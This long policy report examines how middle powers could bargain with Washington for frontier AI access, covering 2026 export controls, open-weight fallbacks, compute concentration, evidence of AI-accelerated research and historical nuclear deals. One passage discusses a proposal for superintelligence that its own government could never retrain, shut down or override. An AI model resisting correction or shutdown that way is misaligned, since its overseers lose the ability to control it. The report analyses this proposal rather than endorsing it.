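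The government restored access in steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 American companies and federal agencies, and exempted the company's foreign employees from the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a stricter filter that also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5.

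The Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to customers the government approved. This was the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and gave the model to around 20 organisations on 26 June. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the company did not want such control to become routine. After government testing, OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

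### The legal basis

The Commerce Department did not publish its letter to Anthropic, so lawyers had to infer its legal basis. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the department most likely relied on its general export rules, which cover technology as well as goods. His paper *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

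These rules probably do not cover people who use a model online, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and customers receive only the model's answers. American export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software remotely. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access. Washington lifted the June order within three weeks, which left the question open.

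The June 2026 order at first exempted no ally, which made it harsher on allies than a rule the Trump administration had scrapped. That rule, issued by the Biden administration in January 2025, put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control but gave 18 close allies preferential treatment.

### What the episode says about leverage

French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). European leaders met President Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in Evian but did not discuss the order, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute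 RUSI. No ally is publicly known to have threatened to withhold chips, machines or market access.

The order did not test that kind of leverage, because Washington was not trying to win anything from its allies. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that the administration wanted to solve a domestic cybersecurity problem, chose export controls because they were quick, and did not seriously consider how they would affect allies. Threats from the Netherlands or South Korea cannot deter officials who aren't thinking about those countries. Allies would need an arrangement that forces Washington to consider them before it acts, such as a right to advance notice.

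Washington also had its own reasons to lift the order quickly. A long ban would have kept Anthropic's foreign researchers from working on the company's best models and could have damaged confidence in American AI. The harm abroad was small because the order covered only two models, both three days old, and AI Frontiers judged OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Fable 5. A longer ban on all leading American models would do far more damage.

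In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht argued that the order left access parity intact because Americans had lost Fable 5 too. His argument does not hold for Mythos 5, which American organisations got back on 26 June, before foreign ones. Leicht expects ordinary commercial guarantees to help less with restricted models like Mythos. For those, foreign companies would also have to meet American security standards and limit their ties to China.

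### Conditions on continued supply

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, expect such conditions on access to become more common. In *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), they argue that because Washington can restore access selectively, it can ask in return for limits on Chinese technology, security commitments or purchases of American products. The United Arab Emirates accepted terms of this kind in its AI partnership with the United States. Each condition a country accepts makes it harder to switch suppliers, and therefore harder to refuse the next condition.

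The American government has also gained more influence over the developers. After the June episode, Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to its most advanced models in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing for joint testing. The British government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British users still lost access in the cut-off.

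A country that loses access may also face attackers who still have it. Criminals and hostile states can use open-weight models or abuse ordinary commercial accounts, while a hospital or grid operator that obeys the law loses the tool it used for defence. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore treat access as a national security issue, though they add that basic failings such as unpatched systems still account for most successful intrusions.

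### Open-weight models as a fallback

No government can remotely switch off an open-weight model that a country has already downloaded. How useful the model is depends on how far it trails the best closed models. AI Frontiers gives the common estimate that the lag is a matter of months, though RUSI considers the evidence for this disputed. The evidence on hacking ability is better. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which outscored the previous best open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results of British and American government tests comparing it with the leading closed models.

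| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |
| Browser flaws, out of 41, that let the model run any code it chose | 0 | 20 on average for the most capable |

These scores allow a rough estimate of the lag in months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public models of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as those of eighteen months earlier. That is a doubling about every seven months, so the gap between step 17 and step 28.5 would be about five months. The true lag is probably longer, because the leading models were already near the end of the test and Kimi K3 never managed the hardest kind of browser exploit. However, the testers had turned off the closed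 models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller gap.

Many defensive tasks, such as sorting security logs and reviewing code, don't need the best model. The fallback still needs hardware, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI accelerators to run Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national system for government and critical infrastructure would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They advise governments to store the weights in their own country, because a foreign government could shut down a hosting service just as it can shut down a developer's own service.

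Access to future open-weight models is less certain. In July, Washington was reported to be considering restrictions on Chinese ones, and a group of technology companies including Microsoft and Nvidia objected. Beijing could also stop its companies from publishing their best work. Leicht adds that developers behind the frontier learn partly by studying and imitating the leading models, so they would fall further behind if American companies stopped selling those models. Countries that lost access to the American models would then have a weaker fallback.

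### Chinese suppliers

Changing model suppliers is much quicker than changing chip suppliers. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Huawei markets the Chinese model DeepSeek in Africa and Latin America, according to RUSI. After the June order, CEPA, an American think tank, saw European and Asian customers looking for more reliable sources of AI.

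If a country relies on a model that a Chinese company runs on its own servers, Beijing can cut off its access, as Washington did. China also has only about a fifth as much AI compute as the United States, so it could supply a few countries that lost American models, but probably not all the middle powers at once. Turning to China could also mean losing American chips or security help. Threatening to turn to China is most useful for a country that could run Chinese open-weight models on its own computers, because it wouldn't have to rely on Beijing afterwards.

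### Making a cut-off costly for the seller

Forethought suggests that middle powers should adopt American AI widely, because the more they use it, the more AI companies would lose by cutting them off. But wide adoption also increases what users would lose from a cutoff, usually by more. Companies normally pay for a model only if it is worth at least its price to them, so a company with no substitute loses at least as much as the seller does. If it can switch to a rival's similar model, it loses little, while the original seller loses the whole sale. Adoption therefore helps a country bargain mainly when its users can change suppliers easily.

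The seller's loss may not matter much to the government that orders the cutoff. If a third of Anthropic's revenue still came from abroad in the third quarter of 2026, foreign sales were worth about $60 million a day. Losing all of them for 19 days would have cost the company roughly $1.2 billion but had little effect on the American government.

Commercial pressure works better when the seller has influence in Washington. AI Frontiers says the US government let Nvidia sell chips to China because the Chinese market was so important to the company. Anthropic had much less influence in June, since it was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon. A country is safer if it buys from several American developers, so that more than one has a reason to object.

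### Building a frontier model together

A country with its own frontier model would not need to fear an American cut-off. Leicht estimates in *The Moonshot* that a coalition of middle powers could build one for about $500 billion over four years, but gives the individual figures only as orders of magnitude.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced AI chips and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
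| Subsidies and payments to limit political opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff, including buying out their shares in American labs | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Computing before the new data centres open | $25 billion |
| Power and grid connections | $13 billion |
| Use of American coding agents | $3 billion |

The EU, Canada and Australia, which Leicht considers the most likely founders, have a combined GDP of roughly $25 trillion. The project would cost them about half a percent of that GDP each year. Leicht thinks the project could deploy a frontier model about two years after launch if things went well.

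In the interview, Leicht expected a six-month delay to add at least $100 billion to the project's cost, as chips became scarcer and American developers moved further ahead. At that rate the cost would reach $1 trillion in two and a half years. Leicht fears it could rise faster, so that governments spend months agreeing on $600 billion and then find they need about $1 trillion.

The United States could stop the project by withholding chips or coding agents. Leicht proposes that members threaten to withhold lithography machines, materials and perhaps memory in return. This use of their position in the chip supply chain is more promising than most, because members would ask Washington only to let Nvidia keep selling to them, which Nvidia would also want. But it would leave them little leverage for anything else. The coalition would also add another competitor to the race, which would not help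 a government that wanted AI development to slow down.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* says these countries' existing and planned compute could probably produce frontier models within a few years, though keeping up with the frontier would need much more investment. Woodward and Rogoyski consider frontier training unrealistic for countries with little or no AI capability.

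Leicht doubts that the project will happen and still prefers access deals. Leicht also rejects the cheaper option of a model that stays a few months behind the leaders, because countries can buy something better if American models remain on sale, and a second-best model is not enough if Washington cuts off access. *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, warns that this all-or-nothing argument could be used to justify doing nothing. The argument also overlooks short interruptions like the one in June, for which a slightly older model would be a useful stopgap.

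### Forethought's two-stage plan

Forethought's newsletter sets out a two-stage plan for middle powers. In the first stage, they would keep as much economic and military strength as they can while AI advances rapidly. They would get access to frontier models by hosting data centres, investing in developers and supporting American foreign policy, and they would build ties with China in case Washington refuses them access. Forethought doesn't recommend that they build their own frontier models, because catching up would be very hard.

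Access to American and Chinese models might be enough to keep middle powers prosperous. AI creates value only in combination with things like factories, skilled people and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If developers compete on price, much of the gain could go to the owners of those assets. That outcome depends on several developers continuing to sell similar models abroad, which an American export order could prevent.

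Forethought suggests protecting a deal that exchanged chips for access by giving allies the means to destroy American data centres if Washington broke its promise. This would address the commitment problem because the threat would remain after the chips had lost their bargaining value. But Washington would have to accept a grave vulnerability at home, and none of today's levers seems strong enough to make it agree.

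The second stage is a safeguard in case the United States heads for total dominance anyway. Besides a pause, middle powers would demand that developers design superintelligence to refuse to help any government crush them. This would give them influence over how companies build AI, rather than access to it. For the promise to bind, the American government would have to be permanently unable to retrain, shut down or replace the system. That is a larger concession than optimists suggest when they argue that the United States would give up little because it could still grow rich and protect itself. Other countries would also struggle to verify the promise by inspecting a training run, because they would need to know who would win a conflict between the system and everyone trying to override it.

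Forethought advises middle powers to start pressing for the second stage now, because they lose leverage by waiting. For example, it suggests demanding to see the specifications for how AI systems used by the American government should behave. Wide adoption in the first stage makes waiting even riskier, since a country without a fallback has more to lose each year from the retaliation a demand might provoke. Asking to see a specification is a small enough request that a government could make it when it asks for access, before its hospitals and ministries depend on the models.

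## The speed of AI progress and the concentration of compute

How much a middle power loses by waiting depends mainly on two trends. A few American companies own a growing share of the world's AI compute, which makes it harder for other countries to build a rival or to hurt those companies by closing one site. AI progress may also be speeding up, in which case the United States would sooner stop needing its suppliers, or come to value its lead too much to slow down for anyone. The figures on compute are fairly solid, but the evidence on speed comes largely from one company, and most of it is not public.

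### Where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them

The shares of the world's AI compute given earlier, 75 percent for the United States, 15 for China and 5 for the EU, are late-2025 estimates from *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. Epoch AI, a research institute, had found nearly the same American and Chinese shares in its May 2025 map of large chip clusters. Its *Geopolitics of AI* has a newer count, published in October 2026 and based on customs records, of where chips have gone since 2022. It puts 72 percent in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The methods differ, so the lower numbers don't show that either country's share has fallen.

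Those shares measure where compute is located, but its ownership is changing faster. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Owners often rent their chips out, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most developers of frontier models don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI also notes that American export rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips outside China, so China's share of compute by location understates what its developers can use. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute.

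A middle power that hosts a data centre controls the building and the electricity. It usually doesn't decide who uses the chips, and the US government can block replacements. A country's leverage may therefore grow much less than its share of compute.

Forecasters don't expect shares of AI compute to change much. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 the United States will have a little under 70 percent, China 15 percent (up from 11), Europe around 5 percent and other countries 11 percent. China's rise is uncertain, because Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. South Korea's memory production therefore gives it potential leverage over China as well as the United States.

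### Growth and spending

The absolute gap in compute is growing even where shares are steady. Installed AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, reaching the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If the EU has 5 percent of that and the United States 75 percent, the gap between them is 12 million chips. Another year of such growth at the same shares would widen it to 39 million.

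Growth in AI computing power has slowed somewhat. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023, and that total capacity grew 2.6 times in the latest year. By the halt formula used earlier, a one-year stop in chip supplies with no replacements would cut the next year's planned compute by 62 percent if capacity were growing 2.6 times a year, compared with 70 percent at 3.3 times.

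Capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than raw processing power. Epoch AI's index of this capacity also counts memory and the links between chips. At that growth rate, a one-year halt in supply would deny developers 78 percent of the capacity they would otherwise have. As developers spend more of their compute on agents, countries that supply memory may therefore keep more leverage than figures for raw processing power suggest.

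The EU plans to spend far less than the American companies. The €10 billion of public money for its gigafactories is meant to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. At the rate Brookings expects for 2026, the five American companies would spend that €30 billion in about 18 days. The EU has also scaled back its ambitions while others have expanded theirs. It spoke of €20 billion for the gigafactories when it announced the programme in February 2025.

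### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The equivalent of two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic staff and studying internal test scores, training compute, staffing and AI usage. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

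The main measurement is Anthropic's version of an index published by Epoch AI, which combines a model's scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to tests than its rivals' models. The rivals may also have sped up less.

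METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration in AI progress. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of it, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which found that several measures of capability sped up from 2024, included the same warning.

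Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers go faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full assessment. Foreign governments have no similar way to obtain it, except perhaps the EU through its AI Office, whose authority over internal research is disputed.

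Anthropic's November announcement that it had met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration is harder to interpret, because it was based on expected models, not current ones. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in practice. The measured rate of 1.9 has too wide a margin of error to settle the point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already passed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk.

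Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

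The two statements may both be true if AI helps a great deal but each further gain is harder to find. The October report deserves more weight than an interview because it is based on measurements. On current evidence, Anthropic has probably sped up by more than a third, but it would be rash to assume that the whole industry has.

### How faster research changes the value of chips

In Cotra's model, doubling the pace of AI progress takes a much larger increase in research labour. Progress comes from more training compute and from better software, which gets more out of the same chips. If overall progress doubles while training compute grows as before, better software has to supply all of the increase, so Cotra estimates that software progress must be 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need chips for experiments, and if labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of software progress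 rises only with the square root of labour. Using a cautious range of 2 to 3 times for software, Cotra concludes that AI must be multiplying researchers' labour by 4 to 9. Easy ideas also run out faster, which raises the present figure to perhaps 10. Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about 12.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of what happens to the leverage of chip suppliers. Count the old rate of progress as 1 unit a year, and let c be the part that came from more chips. Software supplied 1 − c before and must supply 2 − c now, so it has sped up by a factor of

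(2 − c) / (1 − c)

That factor is 2.5 if c is a third and 3 if c is a half. Chips would then have provided a third to a half of yearly progress before the speed-up, but only a sixth to a quarter now.

| | Progress that comes from more chips | Setback from a one-year halt, if software progress continues |
|---|---|---|
| At the old pace | A third to a half | 4 to 6 months |
| At twice the old pace | A sixth to a quarter | 2 to 3 months |

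The developer loses the same amount of progress from the halt in both rows, but a developer moving twice as fast makes it up in half the time. However, the table understates the chip suppliers' leverage. AI systems that do research need chips to run and to conduct experiments, so a halt would slow software progress too. If software progress stopped altogether, the setback would be a full year, the same as when counting compute alone. The actual setback is between two months and a year, and nobody outside the laboratories has the data to narrow that range.

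AI could also reach a capability threshold sooner if better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, because the gains could compound. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic's Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027. American officials who expected this might rule out a pause well before it happened, regardless of who still controlled the chips.

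### What could slow it down

Parts of research that AI can't speed up may hold back the rest. Kwa, a METR researcher, considers the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and the other half can't go any faster, even instant coding would only double output. A reader of Kwa's analysis described a product development team that could test ideas faster but found good ones about as often as before. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

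Chips are a more visible limit on AI progress. Epoch AI explains that the top laboratories have increased their compute faster than the world as a whole by taking a larger share of the total. Once they use most of the world's compute, theirs can grow only as fast as total production. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so Epoch AI thinks speeding up production further would require dramatic economic changes. AI may design better chips, but the plants that make them still take years to build.

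Power and money may run short too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1 times a year since 2010, and projected that the leading system would need 9 gigawatts in 2030, nine times the size of the site that Leicht thinks could secure a country equal access to American models. An essay in *Foreign Affairs* by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, with Niall Ferguson and Lisa Klaassen, contrasts America's ageing grid with China's plentiful electricity and shortage of advanced chips. The essay also warns about debt, according to Huxiu's Chinese summary, *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026). The United States paid about $881 billion in interest in 2024, more than it spent on defence, and the essay argues that a great power can't easily afford technological leadership, worldwide commitments and generous welfare at once.

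Any of these shortages would help middle powers by delaying a capability threshold and raising the price of whatever was scarce, whether Taiwanese chips, Emirati power or foreign capital.

### When human-level AI might arrive

Negele and colleagues concluded in December 2025 that AI could plausibly match or exceed people at most economically useful cognitive work between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. They compared expert surveys, forecasting platforms and quantitative models, then checked whether compute, data or algorithms would obviously block progress. Their sources ended in November 2025, before METR's evidence and most of this year's AI results in mathematics. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of frontier laboratories expect superintelligence, a far more demanding standard, within three to five years if models keep improving with scale, but that other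 researchers are more sceptical.

To see roughly how much a faster pace could matter, suppose the 2030 to 2040 window was based on progress at the old rate, and that a faster rate began in January 2026 and continued.

| Pace compared with 2024–25 | Early end of the window | Late end of the window |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 2030 | 2040 |
| 1.4 times (METR, all developers) | Late 2028 | 2036 |
| 1.9 times (METR, Anthropic only) | Early 2028 | Mid-2033 |

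These are not forecasts, because some of the models behind the original window already allowed for acceleration, and progress is unlikely to hold a constant pace, whether faster or slower. But in every row, the early date comes before TSMC's American plants are likely to reach their planned share of its advanced production. A Taiwanese government that uses only the Arizona construction schedule to estimate when it will lose leverage could be off by several years.

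Human-level AI wouldn't by itself end the need for Taiwanese chips or Dutch chipmaking machines. Each chip could do more useful work, so compute would be more valuable and a cut-off would hurt more. That added leverage could help a government that wants access. For one that wants a slowdown, Washington's growing reluctance to pause is likely to outweigh the added leverage.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

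*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, 2026) sorts possible futures by the speed of frontier progress and by the frontier premium, which is the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. The last two columns of the table are this report's own judgements, based on the levers described so far.

| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Levers for access | Chance of influencing development |
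|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Chips, chipmaking machines, memory, sites that open quickly | Poor, because the leader has most to lose by slowing down |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Sites, cooperation on security, chips | Better, since there is time to negotiate conditions |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Little needed for models, but chips to run them matter | Poor, because there are too many capable developers |
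| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Little needed | Mixed, with market rules the best tool |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others can't copy, partly because developers learn to stop rivals from training on their models' answers. America keeps its lead in chips, and its gap with China grows quickly. Washington then has the means and the motive to restrict the best models. Winter-Levy and colleagues think a position in the supply chain may be the best protection for some countries here. They also consider such positions valuable in almost every other scenario, which is a reason to invest in them before knowing which scenario will occur.

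When frontier AI is only slightly better than cheap substitutes, a country can use its leverage more freely but has less to gain from it. A government that wants to slow AI would also have to restrain developers in many countries, including some that don't depend on the same suppliers.

The Carnegie paper acknowledges that the variables are linked, because scaling that needs enormous compute could produce both fast progress and a large gap. Current evidence from Anthropic points to fast progress, while evidence from Google is mixed. On released models, the premium still looks like a matter of months. But Epoch AI finds that six leading Chinese AI companies earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Huawei's output is also falling behind Nvidia's. The gap in compute is therefore likely to widen.

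Outsiders may also underestimate the lead of American developers, who hold stronger models than the ones they sell and use them for their own research. Governments that compare only the products on sale could conclude that cheap models are nearly good enough, and fail to use their leverage over chips and sites just as the best systems were getting further ahead.

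## Nuclear bargaining from 1943 to 1995

Governments have bargained before over a technology that one country was about to dominate. The United States relied on uranium from a Belgian colony and the early work of British scientists to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Belgium and Britain got written promises in return. In the 1960s, states without the bomb bargained over whether they would renounce it for good. Most of the records are now public, so readers can see what each source of leverage obtained and when it stopped working.

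### Belgium and the Congo's uranium

At the end of the war, geologists thought uranium was rare and lay mostly in a few rich deposits, according to *The secret search for uranium in Cold War Morocco* (Physics Today). The richest was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. In September 1944 the Belgian foreign minister sent the American ambassador in London the agreed text of a uranium deal (Spaak 1944, *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador*). Belgium would deliver ore containing about 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide, and would give the United States and Britain first refusal on all Congolese uranium until the contract was complete and for ten years afterwards.

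In return, article 9(a) promised Belgium a share "on equitable terms" if the two governments decided to use the ore commercially for energy. Belgium also agreed not to use the ore for energy without their consent. The deal's weakness was that the buyers would decide when commercial use had begun, and until then they owed Belgium only the price of the ore.

Belgium tested the promise early in 1947 by asking to have its scientists join research on industrial uses. The British Foreign Office replied that the article covered use rather than research, and that nobody had yet decided to use uranium commercially. Marshall (1947), in *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in Belgium*, agreed with this reading but told the ambassador that the main American objection was legal. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 banned sharing information on industrial uses until Congress was satisfied with international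 safeguards.

Belgium was refused in 1947, when its leverage was probably strongest. That year the United States got 1,440 tons of uranium concentrate from the Belgian Congo, 137 tons from Canada and none from its own mines, according to The Conversation's *How a rich uranium mine thrust the Congo into the centre*, an extract from the book *Spies in the Congo*.

In 1950 Belgium opened new talks. Its negotiator, Governor-General Pierre Ryckmans, argued that the Congo was using up a unique asset and should have something to show for it. Sir Christopher Steel, for Britain, replied that uranium had no commercial value because its only use was in defence, according to the US State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of Anglo-American-Belgian Representatives at the Department of State* (1951). In the US State Department's *Statement of the Position of the United States and the United Kingdom*,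 the two buyers argued that without a world market the only fair price was one based on the cost of production. The basic price had risen from $1.45 a pound in 1945 to $3.40, and they offered a further $8 million over four years for Belgian atomic research. This added 40 cents, or roughly a tenth, to the price of each of the 20 million pounds they expected to buy. Belgium then asked for a higher tax on uranium, with the proceeds going to the Congo. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, later approved a settlement that gave the Congo more revenue from its uranium and gave Belgium technical help.

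The buyers' offer looks small, given that the Congo was then supplying three quarters of American uranium and the United States was fighting in Korea. The published minutes contain no sign that Belgium threatened to stop deliveries. Such a threat would have been hard to believe, because Belgium relied on the United States to defend it against the Soviet Union. American military planners had also prepared to seize key areas of the Congo by force if Soviet troops occupied Belgium.

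Belgium got reactor technology in 1955, eleven years after the original promise, through agreements with Washington in June and London in November. Under the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement for Co-operation in the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy* (1955), Britain would share classified information on reactors, sell Belgium enriched fuel and let Belgian staff help build Britain's first nuclear power station, at Calder Hall. The buyers kept a first option on 90 percent of Congolese ore for two years and 75 percent for three more. But by then Washington was signing simpler agreements on peaceful nuclear research with many countries that had no uranium to sell, so the ore got Belgium better terms than most countries but not a unique position.

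The table shows how Belgium's lever declined.

| Period | Uranium received, short tons | Congo's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1,577 | 91% |
| 1951 | 3,686 | 76% |
| 1952 (with Britain and Canada) | 3,173 | 62% |
| Year to June 1958 | 26,357 | Under 25% |
| Year to June 1961 (forecast) | 38,430 | Under 12% |

The figures for 1952 onwards come from US Atomic Energy Commission reports. The last two rows are upper limits because they count all overseas suppliers together.

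The Congo produced more uranium in 1952 than in 1947, but American purchases then multiplied, and nearly all the growth came from elsewhere. Washington had begun paying incentives to domestic miners in 1948, according to the US Department of Energy's *Linking Legacies* (2014). Prospectors found ore in many countries, and engineers learned to use poorer grades. US mines supplied none of these purchases in 1947 and 39 percent of a much larger total in 1958.

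The US government expected this. In 1953 its Atomic Energy Commission projected that the Congo would provide 1,700 of 13,100 tons a year by 1960, or 13 percent. In 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, had said he hoped the Congolese deposits would be exhausted within ten years, according to minutes published by the US State Department. By the Congo's independence in 1960, the mining company had sealed the Shinkolobwe mine with concrete.

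Canada replaced much of the Congo's supply, then lost its own bargaining position. In 1958 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected its Canadian purchases to fall from 13,900 tons in fiscal 1960 to 1,550 in fiscal 1963, unless it used its options to buy more.

### Britain's right of consent

In 1941 British scientists concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and the United States proposed working together, but Britain hesitated. By July 1942 the minister in charge, Sir John Anderson, was warning Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was a "dwindling asset" and that the country would soon have little to contribute to a joint project. The Americans restricted the exchange of information the following winter.

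Churchill regained American cooperation in the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943. Britain and the United States promised never to use the bomb against each other, or "against third parties without each other's consent" (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*). In return, Britain let the American president decide what commercial benefits it would receive after the war. The consent clause gave Britain a formal veto over how the leading state used its technology. No middle power has come close to obtaining such a veto over AI. In July 1945, Britain consented to the use of the bomb on Japan.

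The Quebec Agreement began to fail as soon as the war ended. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* describes how President Truman later told Prime Minister Attlee that the phrase covered only basic science, and that he had never agreed to help Britain build plutonium plants. In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act, which ended most nuclear sharing. Most members of Congress had voted on it without knowing that the agreement existed.

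Britain still had uranium. Under a temporary arrangement of July 1946, it took half of all new ore, far more than it could use, while the American programme ran short. The British stockpile had reached about 3,200 tons, roughly two years of American supply at the 1947 rate. When talks opened late in 1947, the British delegates had instructions not to ship any of it.

The British gave way within weeks. Under the *modus vivendi* of 7 January 1948, the United States took all Congolese production for two years and most of the British stockpile, and the consent clause lapsed. In exchange, the Americans would share information in nine agreed areas, as far as their law allowed. In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948), Lovett told a congressional committee that the information terms heavily favoured the United States.

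Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper had pressed hard to end the consent clause. Both would soon vote on the Marshall Plan, the aid programme that Britain badly needed. Britain also wanted American protection, and the American negotiators argued that no Western country would be safe if bomb production slowed. Withholding its uranium stockpile could have hurt the Americans, but Britain had too much to lose by doing so.

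Attlee tried to recover part of the veto in December 1950, after Truman alarmed him by appearing to consider using the bomb in the Korean War. *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (Jessup, 1950) records that Truman promised to consult Britain before using the bomb but refused to put this in writing. American officials then kept the promise out of the official record. The public statement said only that the president wished to keep the prime minister informed.

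Britain did better where it owned something the Americans needed. In January 1952 Truman and Churchill announced that any use of American air bases in Britain in an emergency would be a joint decision. This right was narrower than the one Britain lost in 1948, since the United States could launch from elsewhere, but it depended on British territory rather than a wartime favour.

### What Britain regained in 1958

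Britain tested its own atomic bomb on 3 October 1952. Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear* dates the first successful British hydrogen bomb test, which yielded 1.8 megatons, to 8 November 1957. An older London Review of Books article, *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, argued that none of the 1957 tests was of a true hydrogen bomb, but records released later support the November date. In July 1958 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act, and on 3 July the United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defense Agreement, according to the US Department of Energy's *US–UK Mutual Defense Agreement Marks 60 Years*.

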